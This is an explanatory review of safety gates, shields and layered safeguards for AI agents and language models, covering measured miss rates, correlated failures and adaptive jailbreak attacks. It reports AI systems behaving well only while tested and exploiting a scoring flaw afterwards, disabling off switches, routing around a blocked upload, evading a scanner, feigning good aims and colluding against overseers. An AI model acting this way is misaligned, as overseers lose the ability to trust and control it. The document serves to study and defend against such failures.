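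Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger that the tests contained, so the results show how well the gate handles dangers already described. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow, protecting only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on pouring liquids that would stop a robot from watering a houseplant.

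### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A correct rule gives no protection if the agent can skip the check, so Dobrin and Chmiel run their gate as a separate process that every consequential action must pass through.

The design also makes the agent depend on the gate, so that disabling the gate disables the agent. The agent does not start if it can't reach the gate, and it stops taking consequential actions if the gate is unavailable for longer than a set time. However, this means anyone who can overload the gate can halt the service.

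The web server, the application, the point where the agent calls a tool, and the client software each have a checkpoint that can refuse an action. If a request bypasses one checkpoint, another can still refuse it. But all four rely on the same gate for the decision, so if the gate approves everything, they let everything through. To expose this, the system logs each approval and signs the log with a key that the gate doesn't hold. An outsider can compare the approvals with the written policy and find any it forbids, but only after the action has happened.

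Dobrin and Chmiel say that their design doesn't stop planted text from influencing the model, doesn't check what the model writes to users, and can't prevent an operator from signing a bad policy.

### What the code guarantees and what the rules must get right

A gate's decision is deterministic once the facts are established. If the gate recognises a command that a rule forbids, it always blocks that command. Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code separates these rules from the lists its classifier uses. An organisation's fixed "deny" rule applies before the classifier evaluates the action, and nothing can override it. The classifier's lists are less strict, because a developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's ordinary block rules.

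Whether a block stops a harmful action depends on whether its rules and the available facts capture the harm. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested this in a working business application. A language model proposed changes to company records, and the application checked that the user had permission and that the request was well formed. In 25 trials without the full set of safeguards, those checks stopped most violations, but two changes went to the wrong record. Both passed the checks because the user was allowed to make such changes and the requests were well formed.

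The full system asks the user to choose when a name matches several records, and to confirm sensitive changes before it makes them. It made no unsafe changes in 25 trials, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. It also completed 23 tasks, compared with 17 without the full safeguards. One reason is that it explained specifically why it rejected a request, which helped the model correct it. In the other version, the model often retried after a generic error or wrongly reported success.

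Consent is also hard to put into rules. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### When an agent learns behind a gate

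Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the action an agent chooses is the one that happens. The standard model, a *Markov decision process*, has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) that it chooses action a in state s.

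Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add a sixth part to make a *modified-action* decision process:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent has policy π. Without a gate, it equals π(a | s). If a gate stops the task whenever the agent chooses a forbidden action, forbidden actions have probability zero and stopping becomes more likely. Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation, or inspects its network, before letting it act.

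Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. The algorithms differ in which action they use for a′, and this determines how they respond to a gate.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the estimate | Response to a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignores it |
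| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually happened | Avoids situations where the gate will intervene |
| Evolution strategies | None; they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Does whatever earns most, including looking safe to the gate |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without the gate. When the gate replaces an action, these algorithms attribute the bad result to the replacement, and they estimate the value of later steps as if the gate will not intervene. The agent therefore has no incentive to evade the gate, but it keeps proposing the forbidden action.

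### A small example with a simulated test

One of their experiments shows the difference. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. In reality, the same two actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task, and the agent gets −3.

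The learned policies were the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task and ignore discounting. The last row shows a policy that none of the algorithms learned.

| Agent | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | 0.6 |
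| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Empirical Sarsa learned that acting in the real environment led to a bad outcome, and it stayed where nobody was checking. Evolution strategies earned the highest reward by behaving well in the test and exploiting a flaw in the scoring afterwards. The agents with the lowest reward are arguably the most useful to the supervisor, because their repeated attempts reveal that flaw.

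An algorithm that ignores a gate on its actions also ignores interference that impairs the agent. In another test, an agent could disable its off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

The reassuring result for Q-learning also depends on conditions that a real gate may break. The proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often during training, which can't happen if the gate always blocks some of them. The training software must also record the action the agent actually took. If it records the action the agent proposed instead, the block looks like an ordinary consequence of that proposal, and even Q-learning will learn to take it into account.

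### Taking the shield away

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of gate a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The agent then obeys the rule from the start of training, provided the model allows for everything the agent's surroundings can do.

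An agent that never experiences an accident may not learn to avoid one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake loses if it hits its opponent or itself. At each junction, their shield calculated the risk of a collision within the next few moves and blocked any direction that was too risky. They trained agents for 270,000 steps, some with the shield and some without, and then had each agent play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

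| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The agents did about equally well with the shield in place, but without it, all three that had trained behind a shield did worse than the one that had trained without one. The differences are too large to be luck over 1,000 games, though they could vary between training runs.

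The agent that received no penalty never lost points for a dangerous move, so the move looked as good as any other. Penalties helped, but even 100 points for each blocked action didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early to be informative, on moves that *could* lead to a collision several steps later. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield needs to keep using it after training.

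*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared withdrawing the shield gradually with removing it at once. The agents moved around small grids and had to avoid traps or other robots that they could not always see. Both changes began after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In the gradual version, the probability of applying the shield shrank to zero. The table gives the average number of safety violations across six tasks.

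| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly, because the agents experienced the consequences of some mistakes while the shield still prevented most of them. Even sudden removal led to fewer violations than never having a shield, the opposite of the result in Snake. The results may differ because the grid agents kept learning after they lost the shield, while Könighofer and colleagues tested the Snake agents without further training. The grid tasks also gave rewards so rarely that unprotected agents often failed before finding any, so early protection helped agents learn the task.

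Gradually withdrawing the shield has a drawback outside a simulation: the agent learns from real violations. Carr and colleagues recommend it mainly where the shield is stricter than necessary and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

### What is known about language-model agents

These experiments used small agents in games and grids. Reinforcement learning for language models usually gives credit to the text the model wrote, including the proposed command, and the model receives a block as another message. This corresponds to recording the proposal, so the Q-learning results offer little reassurance. A language model can learn from blocks, and it may learn to propose either safer actions or actions that the gate misjudges, depending on which the reward favours. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent that was not a language model learned to produce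 inputs that fooled a learned action filter. OpenAI's work on penalised reasoning is the closest evidence for language models, but it made a monitor's verdict part of the reward instead of blocking actions.

Evidence about gates in use comes from models that have finished training. When Claude Code's gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. In one internal case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The gate blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. But an agent can also try to get around a block, as the OpenAI model that got past a scanner did.

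None of this compares a language model trained behind a gate with one trained without it. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer who trains behind a gate has good reason to keep the gate on afterwards. The developer also has reason to count how often the agent *proposes* forbidden actions, because counting only the harmful actions that take effect would hide the agent's dependence on the gate.

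### Why a small miss rate is not enough over a long run

A gate's miss rate applies to one action, but an agent may take thousands. If the gate misses a share m of harmful actions and an agent makes n independent harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a gate misses 0.1% of dangerous actions, the chance that it misses at least one in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance down to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the gate could miss only about one in 100,000. The Claude Code gate missed 17% of real dangerous actions in the March test, and at that rate it is more likely than not to miss at least one of four independent attempts.

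These figures count harmful attempts, so a well-behaved agent might take years to reach 1,000. They also assume that the attempts are independent. If the gate judges a repeated command the same way every time, 1,000 repetitions are no more dangerous than one. If the agent changes its approach after each block, its attempts can be more dangerous than independent ones, because it learns something from each refusal about what the gate will reject.

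Limiting the number of attempts helps. Claude Code, for example, has a limit of twenty blocks per session, and a gate with a miss rate of 0.1% would have only a 2% chance of missing at least one of twenty independent attempts. But the limit applies to each session separately, so a company that runs thousands of sessions still needs to know the total number of attempts.

False refusals also accumulate. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured, a session with 1,000 harmless actions has a 98% chance of at least one false refusal, which is why a block sends the agent back to try again instead of ending the session. False refusals alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 5,000 harmless actions.

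### Harm made of permitted steps

A gate that judges each action separately can approve every step of a harmful plan. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a robot was told to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The first four steps are harmless, and the last is dangerous only because of what the robot is holding and where it is standing. Their gate caught this because its rule checked what the robot was pouring onto. That rule covered 96 dangerous scenarios in the test collection.

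A gate has to block the first action after which an accident becomes unavoidable, which requires a model of what happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A rule against going over the edge is useless if the gate applies it at the edge, because the car can no longer stop. Könighofer and colleagues' shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so an agent can still reach a position where every action is dangerous. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps. On their computer, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, while close to 30 could take minutes.

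In other cases, the harm comes from a combination of steps. A rule that limits each refund to $42 allows five refunds of $40 to the same customer. Sohail and Haider list this kind of problem as a threat, describing it as a workflow whose combined effect exceeds the user's authority. The gate can prevent it by keeping a running total, because exceeding a set total is a definite bad event that a gate can block. But someone has to think of limiting the total first, and the count has to include every agent and session that can issue refunds.

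Claude Code's gate connects steps in several ways. If the agent runs a program it has written, the classifier judges what the program does, and it treats a chain of commands as a single action. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the project. It also checks tasks that one agent hands to another. Without that check, the second agent's instructions would appear to come from the user, even if the first agent had made them up.

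### The theorem on filtering

Better rules can't solve every case. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves limits on what a filter outside a model can detect. Its main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a model, and a second source of prompts that makes that model produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

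The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The best-known version requires squaring a number repeatedly, with each squaring using the result of the one before. Cryptographers consider the assumption plausible but have not proved it. Roughly, the model in the proof has time to solve the puzzle and a filter that runs for less time does not, so the model can act on information that the filter can't read.

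A second theorem covers filters that read the model's output. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, yet no efficient filter can distinguish the two models' outputs, even if it runs longer than the model. The result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it concerns harm that is too hard for the filter to compute.

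The theorems show that such models can exist, but not whether a developer's actual model behaves this way or how often a real filter fails. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. The prompt theorem does not rule out a safe filter with as much computing power as the model, although the developer would then have to establish that the filter itself is safe. Neither theorem rules out controls that read the model's internals, such as probes. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that external filters cannot make AI safe, but their proofs do not establish this for any particular system.

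The limits also matter less for a gate with a narrow task. Ball and colleagues note that filtering output is easy when harm is easy to recognise. A mail server can refuse every message to an outside address without interpreting it, and no hidden instruction changes the address. The theorems apply to the harder task developers give a general-purpose classifier, which is to let varied requests through while blocking every harmful one.

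## Measurements of whole stacks

A gate with fixed rules catches only the patterns somebody has written down, while a language model can judge unfamiliar actions but makes mistakes that are harder to predict. Developers often use both to check an agent's actions, and the benefit of combining them depends on how often they miss the same actions. Yang measured this overlap for one rule layer and four language-model judges.

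### Rules and judges on 1,119 actions

The rule layer has 174 text patterns and doesn't use a model. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each layer examined 1,119 proposed actions and could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions that a gate should block. He hid a written description of each action because it often revealed the answer. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, failed to stop 7 of the 87 dangerous actions in one collection when the descriptions were hidden, but stopped all 87 when they were included.

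The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and Opus missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1.4%, close to the observed 1.3%, or seven actions. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so the expected joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus is 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Other pairs showed the same pattern. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, any two judges equalled 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers on his scale of multiplication-equivalent layers, while the rules and one judge equalled 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together equalled only 1.65, less than the rules with any single judge. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the OpenAI and DeepSeek judges equalled 1.26 as a pair.

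Some actions may be hard for every language model to judge. Yang estimated that this difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' overlap, depending on which layers he used to rate the actions and how he counted misses, so he leaves the cause open. He also found that disguised commands fooled several judges at once less often than plainly written ones did, though he had very few such cases.

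### What an extra layer adds

A layer's own miss rate covers all dangerous actions, but an extra layer helps only with those the existing stack misses. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many more dangerous actions each candidate layer would stop. The totals combine the counts for all four trios, so one action can count more than once. A request for review counts as a miss.

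| Added layer | Misses on its own | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rules stopped four times as many of the remaining actions. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but did not improve any trio. In the collection where they had most of their effect, all four judges had already caught every action they caught. The cloud rules also made the rule layer look less independent of the judges, because they removed misses that only the rule layer had made and left the joint misses unchanged.

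That result comes from one set of rules, and other additions could well catch actions that the judges miss. A team choosing what to improve should therefore start with the cases that get past the whole stack.

### Rules on unfamiliar actions

The 1,119 actions came from three collections. The rules missed 6.2% and 6.1% of dangerous actions in the first two, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third. The rule layer, which Yang had also developed, had been tuned on the first collection. While building the second, its developers added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The third collection covered cloud credentials, databases, software supply chains and other areas that the default rules did not target.

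A change in the kind of work was enough to cause this failure, without an attacker. The rules and a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons on the second collection, but in only 1 of 12 on the third (again counting reviews as misses). Rules that miss half of all dangerous actions let through half of what a judge misses, even if their misses are unrelated to the judge's.

Yang also ran the rules and the three Anthropic judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On Yang's rescaled score, where 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Combining the rules with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but the combined miss rate was no longer close to the product of the separate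 miss rates.

### Why the results do not establish independence

With only seven joint misses, a test can easily fail to detect a real correlation. Yang therefore ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data can rule out a correlation large enough to matter. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. The ratio is 1 for independent layers, and Yang required the whole 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2.

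None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. The interval for the rules and Opus ran from 0.37 to 1.79, and for the rules and GPT-5.5 from 0.31 to 10.02. All four passed an easier test, which required a correlation between −0.30 and 0.30. However, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it even though their misses were plainly related, so Yang rejected it as too weak. His data support a small or zero correlation between the rules and the judges on these actions.

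### When escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review, while the other judges sent between 2 and 17. The experiment included no person to review them. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 looks exceptional, and if it counts as a miss, it looks much like the others. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the counting rule:

| Measurement | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
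|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5's correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions GPT-5.5 adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Effective layers in pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Significant wins for rules and a judge over two judges, on one collection | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although the last two are changes of degree. In each case, counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

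The correct miss rate depends on how many of the escalated actions human reviewers stop. If they stopped 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands mixed in with routine prompts, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 8.7%, close to the worse of the two figures. Reviewers who see only a few suspicious actions might do far better than testers who approve dozens of ordinary ones, so a developer has to measure its reviewers' performance as well as the software's.

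### A judge that changed without notice

Yang sent the actions to Opus 5 in 112 batches, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model served each call. He draws no conclusion about the cause, but Anthropic's safeguards are a likely one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that conversations flagged as cybersecurity risks on Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, and Yang's dangerous actions include commands written as attacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Yang used a coding assistant. For software built directly on its models, Anthropic documents an explicit refusal signal, after which a developer can retry the request on another model.

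The substitution was most common in the unfamiliar collection, where Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions, compared with 50% in the second collection and 32% in the first. Comparing Opus's results across collections without separating the versions would therefore have mixed the effect of a change of task with that of a change of model. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so he kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately. The rules' misses showed little correlation with either version's misses.

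A single judge's error rates can change a lot between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run where Yang fixed the version. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5, though it had raised only 6 in an earlier run under different conditions. The overlap changed much less. In the run with fixed versions, two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. A study of overlap can therefore stay useful across versions, but developers also need current miss rates and a record of which model answered each call.

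### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang's layers judged a fixed list of actions, and nobody was trying to get past them. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tested layers against an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training:

- Two filters looked for improbable or unusual text in the prompt.
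- Two probes read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one in the middle.
- A guard model, Llama Guard, classified prompts and answers.
- An added instruction encouraged the model to refuse.
- An aggregator had the model answer several altered copies of the prompt, and returned an answer from the majority.

The attacker pursued 100 harmful requests. In all 15 pairs of safeguards that the researchers could measure, failures were positively correlated, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. The researchers had expected this because every safeguard surrounds the same model. But the correlation might also arise because some requests are easy for an attacker whatever the safeguards.

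Alotaibi and Ahmed separated these possibilities in a second study, which ran each attack three times and included an unprotected model. They also corrected a flaw in an earlier version of the work, where attacks on different safeguards could share random numbers and so repeat the same search. The study distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether two safeguards, attacked separately, are vulnerable on the same *requests*; whether both miss the same *prompt*, the exact wording that reaches them; and how often an attacker defeats the *assembled stack*, which matters most to a developer.

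### Vulnerable on the same requests

When the attacker faced no safeguard, its successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620, with the three pairs of runs at 0.564, 0.637 and 0.658. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline average and well within the baseline's range. The correlations that could suggest shared weaknesses were therefore no larger than those between repeated attacks on an unprotected model.

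The safeguards still did not fail independently. If two safeguards each fail on 74% of requests and their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 66% of requests, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 55%. The baseline shows only that the experiment gives no reason to attribute this dependence to the particular pairing of safeguards.

Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier for the attacker than others, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. After adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards shared only request difficulty predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The two percentages measure slightly different things, so neither corrects the other.

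The share also depends on the model under attack. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the same adjustment removed only 34%. This model refuses harmful requests much more readily, and without a safeguard the attacker succeeded on about 15% of requests, compared with 74% on Vicuna. With so few successes, the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely for a useful comparison. The Llama-2 results appeared to confirm those on Vicuna after two runs, but no longer did after the third.

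A language model graded the answers. One of the researchers relabelled 618 responses, mostly ones for which the model had given an uncertain verdict or none, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Using the human labels raised the attack success rates by up to six percentage points but did not change the comparison with the baseline.

### Missing the same prompt

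Alotaibi and Ahmed tested which safeguards missed the same wording by giving each one the same 800 prompts from the attacks. One text filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, so both passed on whatever the model wrote. That explains their correlation of 1.000, which would normally suggest an identical blind spot. The other text filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

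A safeguard can also block many prompts while preventing few failures. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, yet its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Most of the prompts it blocked would not have caused a failure in the unprotected model. Running the unprotected model on the same prompts reveals this and adds little work to the experiment.

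### Defeating the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the results of direct attacks on a whole stack with a prediction that a developer might make after testing each safeguard separately. The prediction is that the stack fails only on requests where every safeguard failed.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Attacked as a whole | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
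| Six without the guard, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Two probes, Vicuna | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six without the guard, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The prediction was too optimistic wherever the attacker succeeded often enough to test it. On Vicuna, the six-layer stack improved on its best member by 7.4 percentage points, rather than the predicted 17.4. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

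Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack could explain much of it for the pairs. Two attacks on the unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67%. Combining them as if they were tests of two safeguards would predict a seven-point improvement with no safeguards present. The shortfalls for the four real pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points. Predictions made this way count attacks that fail by chance as protection, and each additional separate test allows more such failures.

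The result of a direct test depends on the attacker as well as the stack. In the first study, results from separate attacks implied that six safeguards combined would fail on 19% of requests, but a direct attack on all six never succeeded. In the second study, a similar stack failed on 57.3% of requests. The search and the thresholds of several safeguards differed between the studies, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the first study's direct test would have thought the stack impenetrable.

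### One strong layer

The guard model provided almost all of the seven-layer stack's protection. Alone, it cut the attacker's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, while the rate against each of the other six safeguards alone stayed between 65% and 75%. Adding those six to the guard brought the rate to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A different kind of attack, which used about one-thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded against the guard on 19.3% of requests. The researchers point out that the guard still withstood about 81% of these attacks, but about 78% failed against the unprotected model too. The guard's 3% therefore applied to only one attacker. A developer who had removed the weaker layers because of that result might have been left with very little protection against another attacker. Keeping those layers would not have helped much either, since most of them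 let through about as many of these attacks as the guard did.

The seven layers also made the model much less useful for ordinary users. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them, Vicuna with the guard refused 26%, and the full stack refused 83%. Separate tests of the safeguards had suggested a rate of 60% for the stack. The stack's refusals included 23 requests, out of 100 tested, that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, the separate tests suggested a refusal rate of 90%, and the stack refused 99.5%.

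Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, and combined with the other layers, they cause refusals that no layer causes alone. Adding the other six layers to the guard reduces attack success by less than one percentage point but raises false refusals on the first set by 57 points.

### How the two studies compare

Both studies found that safeguards built on language models miss many of the same cases, and that a layer's performance on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Both found that the difficulty of the cases explains part of the overlap, but neither could establish that a shared flaw explains the rest. Both recommend measuring the exact stack that will be used.

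Their correlations are not directly comparable, however. Yang's layers all read the same text and none alters it, so he could combine their recorded verdicts to find exactly which actions would get past every layer. His median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of judges measures shared misses on identical inputs. The correlations of 0.488 to 0.646 between pairs of safeguards around Vicuna are based on which requests an attacker eventually got through in separate attempts, often with different wording.

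Whether there is an adaptive attacker matters even more. One of the text filters around Vicuna blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. Yang's rules also match surface text, and he acknowledges that an attacker who knew them could write an action that none of them would catch. The near-perfect multiplication of his rules' and judges' failure rates is therefore evidence only about honest mistakes.

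Neither study tested a complete stack around a frontier model. Yang used recent models as judges but took the actions from prepared collections instead of having an agent produce them. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked two small models from 2023 in single exchanges. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda published a month after Yang's paper, still lists as an open question whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

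The researchers also never varied preference training by itself. The attacker succeeded about five times as often on unprotected Vicuna as on unprotected Llama-2, which suggests that training can matter more than most added safeguards. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. A better experiment would give one model different amounts of safety training and keep the other layers fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest a version of this to test whether the shared model causes the remaining correlation.

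None of these tests included a model with aims of its own. Such a model could choose when to act and which actions to propose, and it might predict well what a similar model would accept. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* warns that language-model checkers often fail for the same reasons as the systems they check. Yang measured whether judges share blind spots with each other. Measuring whether they also share them with the agent would require running an agent that chooses its own harmful actions and recording which ones the judges miss.

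## Conditions that defeat several layers at once

When several layers miss the same cases, the cause is sometimes a single condition that disables them all, as when a model behaves well only while it appears to be under test. A stack can score well until such a condition arises, so researchers have tried to identify these conditions in advance.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai, the source of the ten-layer arithmetic, examined seven methods for making AI systems safe. Three are forms of preference training and fit easily into how companies already train models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses an AI grader that follows written principles. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model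 will outperform the supervisor.

The other four methods are more varied. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. In *representation engineering*, researchers find directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alter the activations along those directions. Activation steering is one version. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the results. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

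Dung and Mai asked which of these methods might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Methods at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety, including weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good aims | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
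| AI systems collude against their overseers | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

The fifth row refers to *emergent misalignment*. Researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. The sixth row applies, for example, when a model makes claims that its human raters can't check.

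RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheap methods, and all three fail under the same five of the seven conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation can also fail through collusion, because they involve a second AI system that the model could collude with. Adding either of them to RLHF therefore covers no new condition, although it might still reduce ordinary errors. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that fits this pattern, in which RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a planted trigger that made a model misbehave.

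In theory, Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions, but they cost more, and companies that fear falling behind have little reason to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue these approaches.

They see combining debate with representation engineering as an opportunity that would take fewer resources. Debate should withstand a deceptive model, because an honest opponent can expose it. Representation engineering should withstand four of the conditions that threaten debate, which leaves dangerous generalisation as the only condition that threatens both. But the pair could also fail if feigned good aims undermined representation engineering while collusion undermined debate. A model that feigned good aims might well collude too.

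The two methods may not work together. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but companies now give models most of their abilities before aligning them. Dung and Mai know of no leading language model that developers have trained through debate.

Most entries in the table are based on argument, and none includes a probability. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, and their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the text describes deception and collusion as possible risks for iterated amplification, but the table marks neither. They also judge that representation engineering sacrifices little performance because they know of no serious loss, though Xiong and colleagues found that steering can weaken a model's refusals.

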